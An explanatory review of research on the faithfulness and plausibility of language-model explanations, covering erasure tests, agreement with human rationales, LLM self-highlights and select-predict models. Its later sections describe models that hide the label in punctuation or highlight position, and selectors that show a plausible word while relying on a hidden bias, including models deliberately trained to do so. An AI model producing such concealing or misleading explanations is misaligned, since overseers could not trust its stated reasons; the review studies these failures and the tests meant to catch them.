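In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether faithfulness tests measure the same thing. They trained three language models to do better on one test at a time, then tested them on the others. Among the four tests that alter the chain of thought, training for one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. If all four measured a single property, we would expect the improvement to carry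 over more often. An evaluator who reports a good result should name the test that produced it instead of calling the explanation faithful.

### Do the assumptions hold for large language models?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for large language models' explanations of their own answers, because all three of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions fail. It is an opinion paper without experiments, and its three arguments vary in strength.

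One objection to the model assumption is that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. This is a real problem for the half of the assumption that seemed safe, that the same reasoning produces the same prediction. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" otherwise, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A test that compares single runs before and after an edit would record many changes that the edit didn't cause.

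However, much of this variation comes from the last step, when the system randomly picks an output according to the probabilities that the model computed. Evaluators can compare those probabilities directly or, if they can't see them, repeat each run many times. Herrewijnen and colleagues reasonably ask only that evaluations take the variation into account.

They also cite evidence that models with comparable performance can have very different explanations. This has less bearing on the assumption, which is about models that make the same predictions. Two models can both be 90% accurate while making different mistakes.

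Removing a comma or changing the spacing of a prompt can change a language model's answer. This doesn't contradict the prediction assumption, though it has been raised as an objection. The assumption implies that the model's reasoning changed too, and it may well have. A model that kept its answer while changing its reasoning would contradict the assumption, and Ju and colleagues' select-predict model did this.

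Sensitivity to wording makes faithfulness tests harder to run, because two prompts that look similar to a person may not be similar to the model. If deleting a word that the explanation highlighted changes the answer, the cause may be the altered wording rather than the lost information. A sensible control is to make edits of the same size that shouldn't affect the answer and count how often they do.

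Herrewijnen and colleagues argue against the linearity assumption on the grounds that a language model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training. For instance, a model may still predict a sentiment after someone has removed every word that expresses one. They conclude that erasure is unsuitable for these models. Yet they also treat erasure as a valid test when they say that an explanation is unfaithful if the prediction stays the same without the words it marks as important.

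If the model ignored the text, erasure gives the right result: removing the highlighted words doesn't change the output, and an explanation that says the model relied on them is false. Erasure can give the wrong result when a model uses the text if it can and its memory otherwise. For example, a model might take a person's birthplace from a sentence in the text, but write the same biography from memory when that sentence is removed. The unchanged output would make a faithful explanation look false.

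Changing information in the prompt can help when deleting it doesn't. If the model repeats a false birthplace given in the prompt, it can use that sentence, and its output doesn't depend on memory alone. This doesn't prove that the model used the sentence in the original prompt, where the text agreed with its memory.

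## Measuring plausibility and comparing it with faithfulness

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because evaluators can ask people whether an explanation convinces them. The result still depends on whom they ask, what they show them and how they combine the answers. Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines give far less advice on these choices than on testing faithfulness. Researchers either compare explanations with human rationales or ask people to judge the explanations directly.

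### Overlap with human rationales

In their ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues gave credit to highlights that partly overlap with the words an annotator marked. Suppose an annotator marks "A superb cast" as the reason for calling "A superb cast, directed by Spielberg" positive. A highlight on "superb cast" isn't identical, but few people would call it a different reason.

One measure is intersection over union (IOU), the number of words in both highlights divided by the number in either. Here two words are in both and three are in either, so the IOU is 0.67. ERASER counts a highlighted phrase as a match if its IOU with a human-marked phrase is above 0.5, and calculates an F1 score from the matches.

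Token F1 compares individual words instead of phrases. Precision (P) is the share of highlighted words that the annotator also marked, and recall (R) is the share of the annotator's words that the explanation highlighted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Highlight | IOU | Match? | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.33 | no | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "superb cast" | 0.67 | yes | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
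| the whole sentence | 0.50 | no | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "Spielberg" | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Highlighting the whole sentence gets a higher token F1 than highlighting "superb", though most readers would probably find "superb" the better explanation. Token F1 and IOU-based F1 can also rank real models differently. DeYoung and colleagues trained a select-predict model on film reviews with and without human rationales. Training with the rationales raised its IOU-based F1 from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered its token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285.

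Importance scores have no natural cut-off, so ERASER evaluates them with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The evaluator goes down the ranked list of words and records precision and recall at each step. A common way to calculate the area is to average the precision at each human-marked word. If a method ranks the words "superb", "Spielberg", "cast", "A", "directed", "by", the marked words are in positions 1, 3 and 4. The precision at those positions is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, averaging 0.81. Swapping "superb" and "Spielberg" would lower the average to 0.64.

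An AUPRC of 0.5 can be good or bad, depending on the dataset. Ranking words at random scored 0.014 on ERASER's medical articles and 0.594 on its common-sense questions.

These measures also treat every unmarked word as irrelevant, but annotators often stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. The original annotators of ERASER's film reviews marked about 7% of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues asked new annotators to mark all the evidence, they marked about 19%. An explanation scored against the original annotations could lose precision for highlighting a convincing phrase that the annotators left unmarked.

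### How far annotators agree

Human rationales are a poor standard if annotators can't agree on them. Simply counting the words on which they agree is misleading, because most words go unmarked. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 words of a 100-word review, and 6 of the words are the same. They agree on 92 words, including 86 that neither marked. If they had chosen their words at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

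κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. DeYoung and colleagues measured κ for six of ERASER's seven datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | κ | Documents checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Find a treatment's effect in a trial report | 4,761 | – | – |
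| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from Wikipedia | 3,583 | 0.62 | 199 |
| Movie Reviews | Classify a review as positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 | 96 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 | 24 |
| MultiRC | Judge an answer to a question about a passage | 303 | 0.73 | 99 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice common-sense question | 28 | 0.62 | 100 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 0.74 | 9,807 |

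They describe the agreement as substantial or better, but the value for FEVER comes from only 24 documents, and its annotators chose whole sentences, which leaves less room for disagreement than choosing words.

For BoolQ and e-SNLI, κ measures how well each of three annotators agrees with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own vote. Three people who each marked half the words at random would agree with their majority on 75% of words, which gives a κ of 0.5. If they each marked a tenth of the words at random, κ would be about 0.26. The published values therefore overstate how well two annotators would agree with each other.

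Annotator agreement also depends on the subject. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 for film-review sentences and 0.46 for hate speech, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. The film-review annotators were checking highlights that a language model had produced, which probably made it easier for them to agree.

Agreement can be low even when annotators work carefully. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that people with different backgrounds and values may explain the same hate-speech label differently, so scoring against a single reference rationale can penalise a valid explanation. One option is to keep the disagreement in the data, for example by giving a word a score of 0.67 if two of three annotators marked it. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compared "hard" and "soft" ways of representing rationales for hate speech and found that the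 softer ones scored better on the evaluation measures.

#### Workers and instructions

Some disagreement does come from poor work or vague instructions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, had crowd workers mark the important words in 100 film-review sentences and 100 common-sense questions. They first recruited workers with approval rates above 80% on earlier jobs. These workers marked no words in about 17% of their annotations of the questions, even though the instructions said such work would be rejected. Requiring higher approval rates helped, but some workers in every group marked only the first words or apparently random ones. Chiang and Lee eventually chose reliable workers by hand.

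They then gave these workers different instructions. Workers marked 21% of the words in the film-review sentences when asked for words whose removal would lower their confidence in the label, and 45% when shown examples in which whole phrases were marked. The table gives the average κ between each of two explanation methods and whichever of three annotators agreed with it best.

| Instructions | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
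|---|---|---|
| Mark words whose removal lowers confidence | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Follow examples that mark whole phrases | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Integrated gradients looks more plausible under one set of instructions than under the other, although the model and the explanations are the same. Anyone reporting a plausibility score should therefore include the exact instructions.

### Asking people to judge the explanations

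People can judge an explanation's plausibility directly, without requiring it to match the words one annotator selected. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), crowd workers compared explanations from two text classifiers and judged that the classifier that had learned from human rationales gave explanations that better supported its decisions.

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 language model explanations on a three-point scale. The paper used these ratings only to check that extra training hadn't made the explanations worse for readers. It measured faithfulness without human judges, by comparing the parts of the input that influenced the model's answer with those that influenced its explanation. This is a sensible way to keep plausibility and faithfulness separate.

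A difference in plausibility can look small or large depending on how the question is asked. Zhong and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each of two attention displays was a sensible explanation and, if both were, which they preferred. In about 700 responses on MPQA, a dataset about people's attitudes, workers found the display from the model trained on human rationales sensible 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the model trained without them. In the same responses, they preferred the first model's display by 34.7% to 18.0%, or 66% of the time excluding ties.

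#### What the raters see

Most human rationales, including those in Chiang and Lee's study, justify the correct label because annotators saw that label and not the model's answer. If a classifier calls "A dull plot, even for Spielberg" positive, a human rationale for "negative" can't show whether the classifier's explanation would convince anyone that the review is positive. To test that, the evaluator has to show people the model's answer and its explanation.

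Zhong and colleagues avoided the problem by using only sentences that both models classified correctly with confidence above 0.5. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it excludes explanations that might persuade someone to accept a wrong answer.

#### Who the raters are

Plausibility also depends on the reader's expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed. A plausibility score should therefore come from the kind of people who will use the explanation.

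*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared physicians' assessments of language models' medical answers with laypeople's trust in them. It describes the physicians' assessments as measuring faithfulness, but they are better understood as measuring plausibility to experts.

### Scoring the same explanations on both properties

Training attention on human rationales improved both plausibility and faithfulness on GFBF, Zhong and colleagues' dataset about helping and harming. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the model without this training gave the most attention to "Medicare", while the model with it focused on "hurt".

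Zhong and colleagues counted how many words a reader would have to check to find the most influential one. They also added up the attention weight on all the words ranked above it. If "Medicare" ranks first with a weight of 0.5 and "hurt", the most influential word, ranks second, the total is 0.5. A random ranking should average about 0.5. On GFBF, untrained attention was worse than random, averaging 0.78 for correct predictions and 0.73 for wrong ones. Training lowered these figures to 0.10 and 0.16, and 100 human rationales were enough for most of the improvement.

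On MPQA, the total for the trained attention that workers preferred was 0.688, also worse than random.

Zhong and colleagues attributed the MPQA result to the dataset's longer human rationales. These averaged more than four words, compared with fewer than two on GFBF, and included phrases such as "dissatisfaction over", where the model may not need "over". The test may also suit MPQA less well, since masking one word at a time can miss the influence of a longer phrase.

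#### ERASER's results

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME on the same models. The table covers the five datasets on which they used BERT. The comprehensiveness scores are averages over several cut-offs, and higher scores are better.

| Dataset | AUPRC: attention | AUPRC: LIME | AUPRC: random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
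| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 |

On film reviews, MultiRC and CoS-E, attention agreed better with human rationales, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME did better on both measures. Choosing a method by its agreement with human rationales would therefore also give the more comprehensive one on two of the five datasets.

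LIME has an advantage on erasure tests, but the result for film reviews doesn't depend on LIME. Plain gradients, which don't involve removing words, also had a lower AUPRC (0.385) and a higher comprehensiveness (0.142) than attention. The results for ERASER's two datasets of very long documents are harder to interpret because the models were poor classifiers and comprehensiveness was close to zero for every method.

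ERASER departs from Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines in two ways, although its first version predates them. One is that it uses the average length of human rationales to set the length of a highlight, which brings human judgement into a test of faithfulness. The comprehensiveness scores above avoid this problem because their cut-offs are fixed percentages of the text.

The other, more important departure from the guidelines is in how DeYoung and colleagues evaluate select-predict models. They regard these models as inherently faithful because the part that predicts the label receives only the selected words. They therefore report only how well the models' highlights agree with human rationales, whereas under the guidelines, built-in explanations should be tested in the same way as any others.

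#### Phrases and fragments

The form of an explanation can also affect the two scores differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared highlights of single words with highlights of interacting phrases. The phrases agreed better with human annotations but had lower comprehensiveness. Single words often agreed with the annotations less than a random baseline did. This is partly expected, because people tend to mark phrases that make sense on their own, while words that only make a highlight readable don't improve its score on an erasure test.

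A legal study shows that highlights can score well on faithfulness and still be unreadable. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a version of BERT to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and used a method called MaRC to choose the highlights. They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness using versions where higher is better. MaRC scored 0.61 on sufficiency and 0.78 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random highlights. MaRC searches for highlights with these two properties, so it should do well on both.

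A legal expert then judged the highlights for ten cases in which the court had found a violation. In seven cases, the expert decided that MaRC's highlights neither supported that outcome nor were enough to establish it. The expert decided the same about a second method's highlights in nine cases. Many of the highlights were fragments such as "stated that, based". The expert saw them without the surrounding text, so some might have been more convincing in context. One expert and ten cases are too few to estimate how often lawyers would reject such highlights.

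Namazov and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the expert. The best of three models had an agreement of κ = 0.40 with the expert on whether the highlights were sufficient, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71.

### When language models choose the words

A language model can produce a highlight when asked which words mattered. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares these highlights with ones from methods that use the model's internal numbers. It measures plausibility by token F1 against human rationales, and faithfulness by how often the model's answer changes when the highlighted words are masked. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 after further training on each of two tasks, e-SNLI and identifying a medical professional's occupation from a short biography.

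| Source of the highlight | e-SNLI: token F1 | e-SNLI: answers changed | Biographies: token F1 | Biographies: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, when asked | 30.0 | 22.3 | 59.8 | 16.1 |
| Gradient × input | 49.2 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 18.8 |
| Random words | 26.5 | 28.3 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Human rationale | – | 51.0 | – | 22.3 |

On e-SNLI, the gradient-based method did better on both plausibility and faithfulness. On the biographies, the words the model named were much closer to the human rationales than the gradient-based method's were, but masking them changed slightly fewer answers. That difference is about three texts, so it is safer to conclude only that the large lead in plausibility brought no gain in faithfulness. The model also sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which may help explain why its highlights did worse than random ones on e-SNLI.

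Masking the human rationales changed more answers than masking either method's highlights. The annotators knew nothing about Llama 3, so the result suggests that the trained model relied on much the same words as people do. On such tasks, a plausible highlight will often be faithful too, but evaluators can't know that without measuring both.

By contrast, Llama 2 before further training gave explanations that looked reasonable even though its answers barely depended on the text. It answered "entailment" for over 80% of the e-SNLI examples, and masking every word of the input never changed its answer. When asked which words mattered, it still named words that matched the human rationales with an F1 of 45.7, well above the 26.5 for random words.

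Fayyaz and colleagues measured plausibility on explanations of the correct label and faithfulness on explanations of the label the model predicted. This makes the two scores harder to compare, because they were about different explanations whenever the model was wrong.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, measured plausibility with κ instead of F1. F1 rises with the share of words that people and models select. For example, if an annotator selects half the words and a random highlight also covers half, F1 is about 0.5 and κ is about 0.

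Four language models were asked to highlight the words behind their answers. Their agreement with human rationales was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English film-review sentences, but only between 0.12 and 0.24 on claims about climate change. The human annotators' agreement with each other on the climate claims averaged 0.36, so even a very good explanation could not be expected to score much higher than that.

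On faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle reached the opposite conclusion from Fayyaz and colleagues. In general, masking the words the models named lowered their confidence faster than masking the words gradient-based methods ranked highest. Those methods often gave high scores to formatting markers and source labels such as "Reuters".

However, Brandl and Eberle masked the models' words in order of their measured effect, starting with the largest, but masked the gradient-based methods' words in the order those methods ranked them. When they masked the models' words in random order, the effect was weaker. They also left out texts that the models had misclassified. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, which may account for some of the disagreement, but ordering the models' words by their results on the test gives that kind of explanation a clear advantage.

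## How a faithful highlight can still mislead

In a select-predict model, a selector reads the whole text and picks some of its words, and a predictor outputs the label from those words alone. The selector's choice of words can pass on information that a reader of the highlight will miss. This can happen even though such models seem to make faithfulness tests unnecessary, since the highlight shows exactly which words the predictor had available.

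### Models that select words before predicting

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this design for text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the whole model as:

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

Here x is the text, m_s is the selector and m_p is the predictor. The selector outputs a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each word's representation by its 1 or 0, which blanks out the dropped words. For "A superb cast, directed by Spielberg", the selector output 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 leaves "superb cast".

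Lei and colleagues tried the design on beer reviews with separate ratings for look, smell and other qualities. If the model predicts five stars for look, the highlight might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They trained both parts together to predict the ratings, without showing the model any human rationales, and penalised each selected word and each switch between selected and unselected words. These penalties favour short phrases. For example, "superb cast" has two switches, while "superb" and "Spielberg" have three for the same number of words. In the best version, 96.3% of the words selected for look came from sentences that annotators had marked as being about look.

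A selector that makes all-or-nothing choices is hard to train, because a small change to it usually leaves its choices the same. Lei and colleagues sampled possible highlights and reinforced the ones that worked. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) let each word's value be 0, 1 or something in between, which made ordinary gradient-based training possible.

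Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) avoided joint training in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. Their method, FRESH, first trains a classifier on full texts and scores the words by its attention weights or gradients. It then trains a separate classifier on only the top-scoring words, perhaps 20% of the text. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the second one makes the final prediction.

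Jain and colleagues called the resulting highlights "faithful by construction", and DeYoung and colleagues said much the same of this type of model. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

The design guarantees only that the dropped words can't reach the predictor directly. They can still affect the label by changing which words the selector keeps. Jain and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't readily show why it selected a particular highlight.

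### Answers hidden in the highlight

Suppose the selector infers the label from the full text, then highlights the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then predict the label from which end of the review the word came from. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) uses an example like this and calls the problem degeneration. The highlights are as short as possible and the predictions are as accurate as the selector's, so the training objective doesn't discourage this.

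The paper also shows highlights from trained models. For a negative review that called a beer "really cloudy" and "pretty gross", a model whose selector began by predicting the label highlighted ". looks", "no" and "no".

Jacovi and Goldberg call a highlight a Trojan explanation when it carries information in a way that readers don't expect. It might encode the label in the position or number of the highlighted words, or in punctuation. It could also encode the label by leaving something out. If the highlight for every positive review contains a favourable word, a highlight without one can mean "negative".

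Jacovi and Goldberg ran two experiments to look for these signals. In the first, they trained another network to predict the select-predict model's decision from only the pattern of 1s and 0s, without the words. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of decisions predicted correctly. A dash means that training failed.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
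|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News (four topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

The second experiment predicted each model's decisions using only the highlight's length and counts of features such as commas, full stops and capital letters. On IMDB, these predictions were correct for 57.8% of decisions by Lei and colleagues' model and 52.5% by FRESH. The same counts from the full reviews predicted 51.2%.

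Jacovi and Goldberg found it surprising that the pattern alone did better than chance, but accepted that this doesn't prove the predictor used it. For example, if reviewers tend to put praise at the end, a highlight chosen for what its words say will usually be near the end of a positive review. The pattern also reveals the length of the text, since it has an entry for every word. This probably matters little on IMDB, where length and punctuation counts from the full text were almost useless. But on AG News those counts predicted 41.4% of decisions, so length may explain part of the result there.

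The punctuation results have the same weakness. Even when highlights are chosen for the meaning of their words, one that marks country names in a world-news article will contain more capital letters than one that marks "software" in a technology article. For FRESH on IMDB, the advantage over the full text is only 1.2 percentage points, which means little without a margin of error. A more direct test would keep the pattern, replace the highlighted words with neutral ones and check whether the predictor still gave the same label.

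#### Highlights that can't be the reason

Stronger evidence comes from graph neural networks, which process items connected by links. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, studied networks with the same two-part design. For one dataset, they represented film-review sentences as graphs and made sure each had exactly one comma and one full stop. Because both marks were always present, neither could indicate the sentiment.

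They then trained three models to highlight punctuation as a code for the label. Two learned to do this almost perfectly, and the third less reliably. All three were between 82.3% and 82.8% accurate, compared with 83.1% to 84.3% for models trained normally. The information about sentiment must have come from words outside the highlight.

This shows that models can hide a code in their highlights, but Azzolin and colleagues had trained these models to do it. They also found a model that did it without such training. When they limited its highlights to 10% of the input, it highlighted punctuation and common function words, and was still 82.5% accurate. A second model highlighted emotional words, and a third highlighted the whole sentence. Models therefore don't always learn a hidden code, but accuracy doesn't show whether a model has learned one.

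Faithfulness tests often missed the planted codes. A sufficiency test that checked whether the label changed rejected just 8% of the highlights from one model and about half of those from the other two. If only the comma is left, the selector can highlight it again and the predictor will give the same label, so the highlight looks perfectly sufficient.

Azzolin and colleagues proposed a harder test, which keeps the highlight and adds back different parts of the rest of the input. Suppose a comma is the highlight for "negative". If the evaluator keeps the comma and adds back only the favourable words, the selector may switch to the full stop, which will change the label. That change would show that the comma wasn't enough to determine the label. With up to 50 combinations per sentence, the test rejected 49% to 62% of the highlights. It still missed many and, like other erasure tests, can wrongly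 reject a faithful highlight if the model reacts oddly to incomplete text.

People can also check for a code by trying to predict the labels from the highlights themselves. Jain and colleagues asked crowd workers to label film reviews from the highlighted text alone. The workers were right 92% of the time with FRESH's highlights and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. So FRESH's highlights contained evidence that people could read, but so did most of the review. When the task was to answer questions about a passage, accuracy was only 69% with FRESH's highlights and 65% with random ones.

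### When the selector has already decided

A highlighted comma looks odd, but readers have less reason to be suspicious when the selector relies on one part of the text and highlights another that sounds like a good reason. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

They imagine a model that wrongly labels this review as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In its training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the label positive. But the selector has learned to imitate human rationales, and people avoid citing a country's name as a reason to dislike a film, so it highlights "disappointed".

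This works because the selector changes how strongly the highlighted word predicts the label. Suppose 1,000 training reviews contain "disappointed" and 600 of them are negative, so the word alone is weak evidence. Now suppose the selector uses the rest of the text to classify the sentiment, is right 90% of the time, and highlights "disappointed" only when it classifies the review as negative. It will highlight the word in 540 negative reviews and 40 positive ones. When the predictor receives "disappointed" as the highlight, the review is therefore negative 93% of the time.

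A developer who saw this highlight would probably conclude that the model handles "disappointed" incorrectly, and might collect more examples of the word. The real fault, a bias about Iran, would remain. The crowd workers' test wouldn't reveal it either, because people would also guess "negative" from "disappointed".

Jacovi and Goldberg's example is fictional, and they didn't measure how often trained models behave this way. Azzolin and colleagues make the example more believable. In a further experiment, they trained models to produce explanations very close to the ones people expected, but the models also relied on information the explanations left out.

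The same doubt applies to a less sinister example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a mixed review that calls a book holder "nice" and sturdy but a little too expensive. One imaginary model highlights only "nice" and predicts "positive". If someone claims that the product's sturdiness didn't affect this decision, the highlight can't show whether this is true, because the selector may have considered sturdiness before it picked "nice". The selector in a second model could also have chosen the label before the highlight, even though that model highlights enough text to summarise the review.

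### The cost in accuracy

Select-predict models are often less accurate than models that use the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg compiled the percentage increase in error for several datasets:

| Dataset | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film-review sentences) | 22.7 | 3.3 | 90.0 |
| AG News | 33.3 | 199.0 | 50.0 |
| IMDB | 22.2 | 12.6 | 14.7 |
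| Movie Reviews | 160.0 | – | 20.0 |

Large percentages can come from small differences. On Movie Reviews, Jain and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.95 for the full text, 0.87 for Lei and colleagues' method and 0.94 for FRESH. If we count 1 minus F1 as error, it rises from 0.05 for the full text to 0.13 for Lei and colleagues' method and 0.06 for FRESH, which gives the 160% and 20% increases in the table.

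The table also can't show which method is best because, as Jacovi and Goldberg warn, the underlying networks differ. FRESH appears to do much worse than Lei and colleagues' method on SST-2, but it did better when Jain and colleagues built both on BERT. FRESH then had an F1 of 0.81 and the older method 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the full text.

Jacovi and Goldberg see the loss of accuracy as another mismatch with human explanations, since people can highlight their reasons without making worse decisions. That is true, but people usually read the whole text before they decide, and they would also make more mistakes if they had to judge a review from 20% of its words.

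A small loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a highlight is good. When Azzolin and colleagues cut one model's highlights from 60% of each sentence to 10%, accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, but the highlights then included punctuation and function words. Training the same type of model to encode its answer in background pixels raised its average accuracy on images of handwritten digits from 41.8% to 94.7%. If a model does almost as well with a very short highlight as with the full text, it is worth checking whether the highlighted words could plausibly carry that much information.

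### Attempts to prevent hidden signals

*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) explains why ordinary training doesn't solve the problem. Training rewards a powerful selector for choosing sensible words only if they help the predictor at that stage. If the selector and predictor can develop a shared code, it works just as well as sensible words.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* added a third network, trained to predict the label from the words left out of the highlight. Training penalises the selector when this network does too well. If the selector highlights only a comma, the third network can still use "superb" to predict the label. The penalty should also discourage a dominant selector, since "Iran" would be left over. But the highlight then has to include nearly all the useful words, which may be impossible if it also has to be short.

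*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) makes selectors compete. One picks words that support a text's true label, while another is trained to pick similar-looking support for that label from texts where it is false. Commas and full stops occur in both kinds of text, so the second selector can easily copy a code that signals the label through punctuation, and using such a code gives the first selector no advantage.

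*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports that other researchers have tried adding noise to the highlights, training the two parts at different speeds, and using human rationales. Using human rationales may make highlights look better without making them more faithful. In the "Iran" example, the selector chose a plausible-looking word because it had learned from human rationales.

Better language models haven't removed the difficulty. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that selectors built on pretrained models still chose worse highlights than those built on GRUs, an older type of network. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone could rule out every code, because the possibilities are endless and what counts as hidden depends on the reader. They instead proposed having the model decide from the full text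 first and selecting the highlight afterward.

A similar problem arises in a more recent method for describing the internal state of large language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn a list of activations into an English description and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. They point out that this objective does not require the description to be readable or related to what the activations represent. To keep the descriptions readable, they trained both models on ordinary summaries beforehand, then penalised the describing model for drifting too far from that starting point.

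Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activations. The description could still be false. Similarly, accurate predictions from a select-predict model show only that the highlight contains enough information to identify the label.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did have some evidence that the words carried their usual meaning. While a model was writing a couplet, the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, and used the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model's activations. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time. Jacovi and Goldberg couldn't show that the predictor used the signals they found because their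 experiments had no similar intervention.

### Are these highlights unfaithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that the highlights are faithful but that faithfulness isn't enough. They took their standard from earlier research, which counted a highlight as faithful if the predictor provably received only the highlighted text. A highlighted comma meets that standard. On this reading, the highlights correctly describe the model's steps, but readers attribute a different purpose to those steps.

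Azzolin and colleagues call the same kind of explanation, one that highlights only punctuation found in every sentence, "unambiguously unfaithful". A model that relied only on that punctuation couldn't predict sentiment, so an accurate model must have used something the explanation leaves out.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces conflicts between faithfulness criteria partly to differences over which claim about the model an explanation expresses. That seems to be the case with the film review. It is true that the predictor received only the word "disappointed", but false that the model chose the label because of that word, since replacing "Iran" would have changed the label.

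If faithfulness means accuracy about how the model reached its decision, we should test the second claim, and the highlight fails that test. The selector is part of the model, so an account that covers only the predictor leaves out the step where the decision was made. Jain and colleagues were more careful than the phrase "faithful by construction" suggests, since they also described their highlights as faithful "with respect to" the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier advised that built-in explanations need the same tests as any others, which also supports testing the second claim.

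A model may lose accuracy because it receives fewer words, but its highlights may still be completely faithful explanations of its mistakes.

Jacovi and Goldberg do identify a problem that a stricter test of faithfulness would not settle. A highlight is only a selection of words, so readers have to decide for themselves whether those words are everything the predictor received, the reasons for its decision, or a summary of the text. A developer who hasn't asked readers how they interpret the highlight can't know which of these claims to test.

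## Matching highlights to what readers take them to mean

People often read a purpose into what they see without noticing. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle with a door in it. When asked to write down what happened, all but one viewer described human actions and feelings. Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024), who recount this study in *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, repeated the experiment and found that the instructions affected what people wrote. When people first watched the film on an ordinary screen without instructions, about 55% of the statements in their accounts had no social meaning. The figure fell to 26% when they watched again and were asked to imagine the shapes as people.

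Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people read intentions into AI systems too. If a translation system always gives "doctor" a masculine form, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs. Someone who sees a highlight may similarly assume that the model summarised the text before deciding, or justified a decision it had already made.

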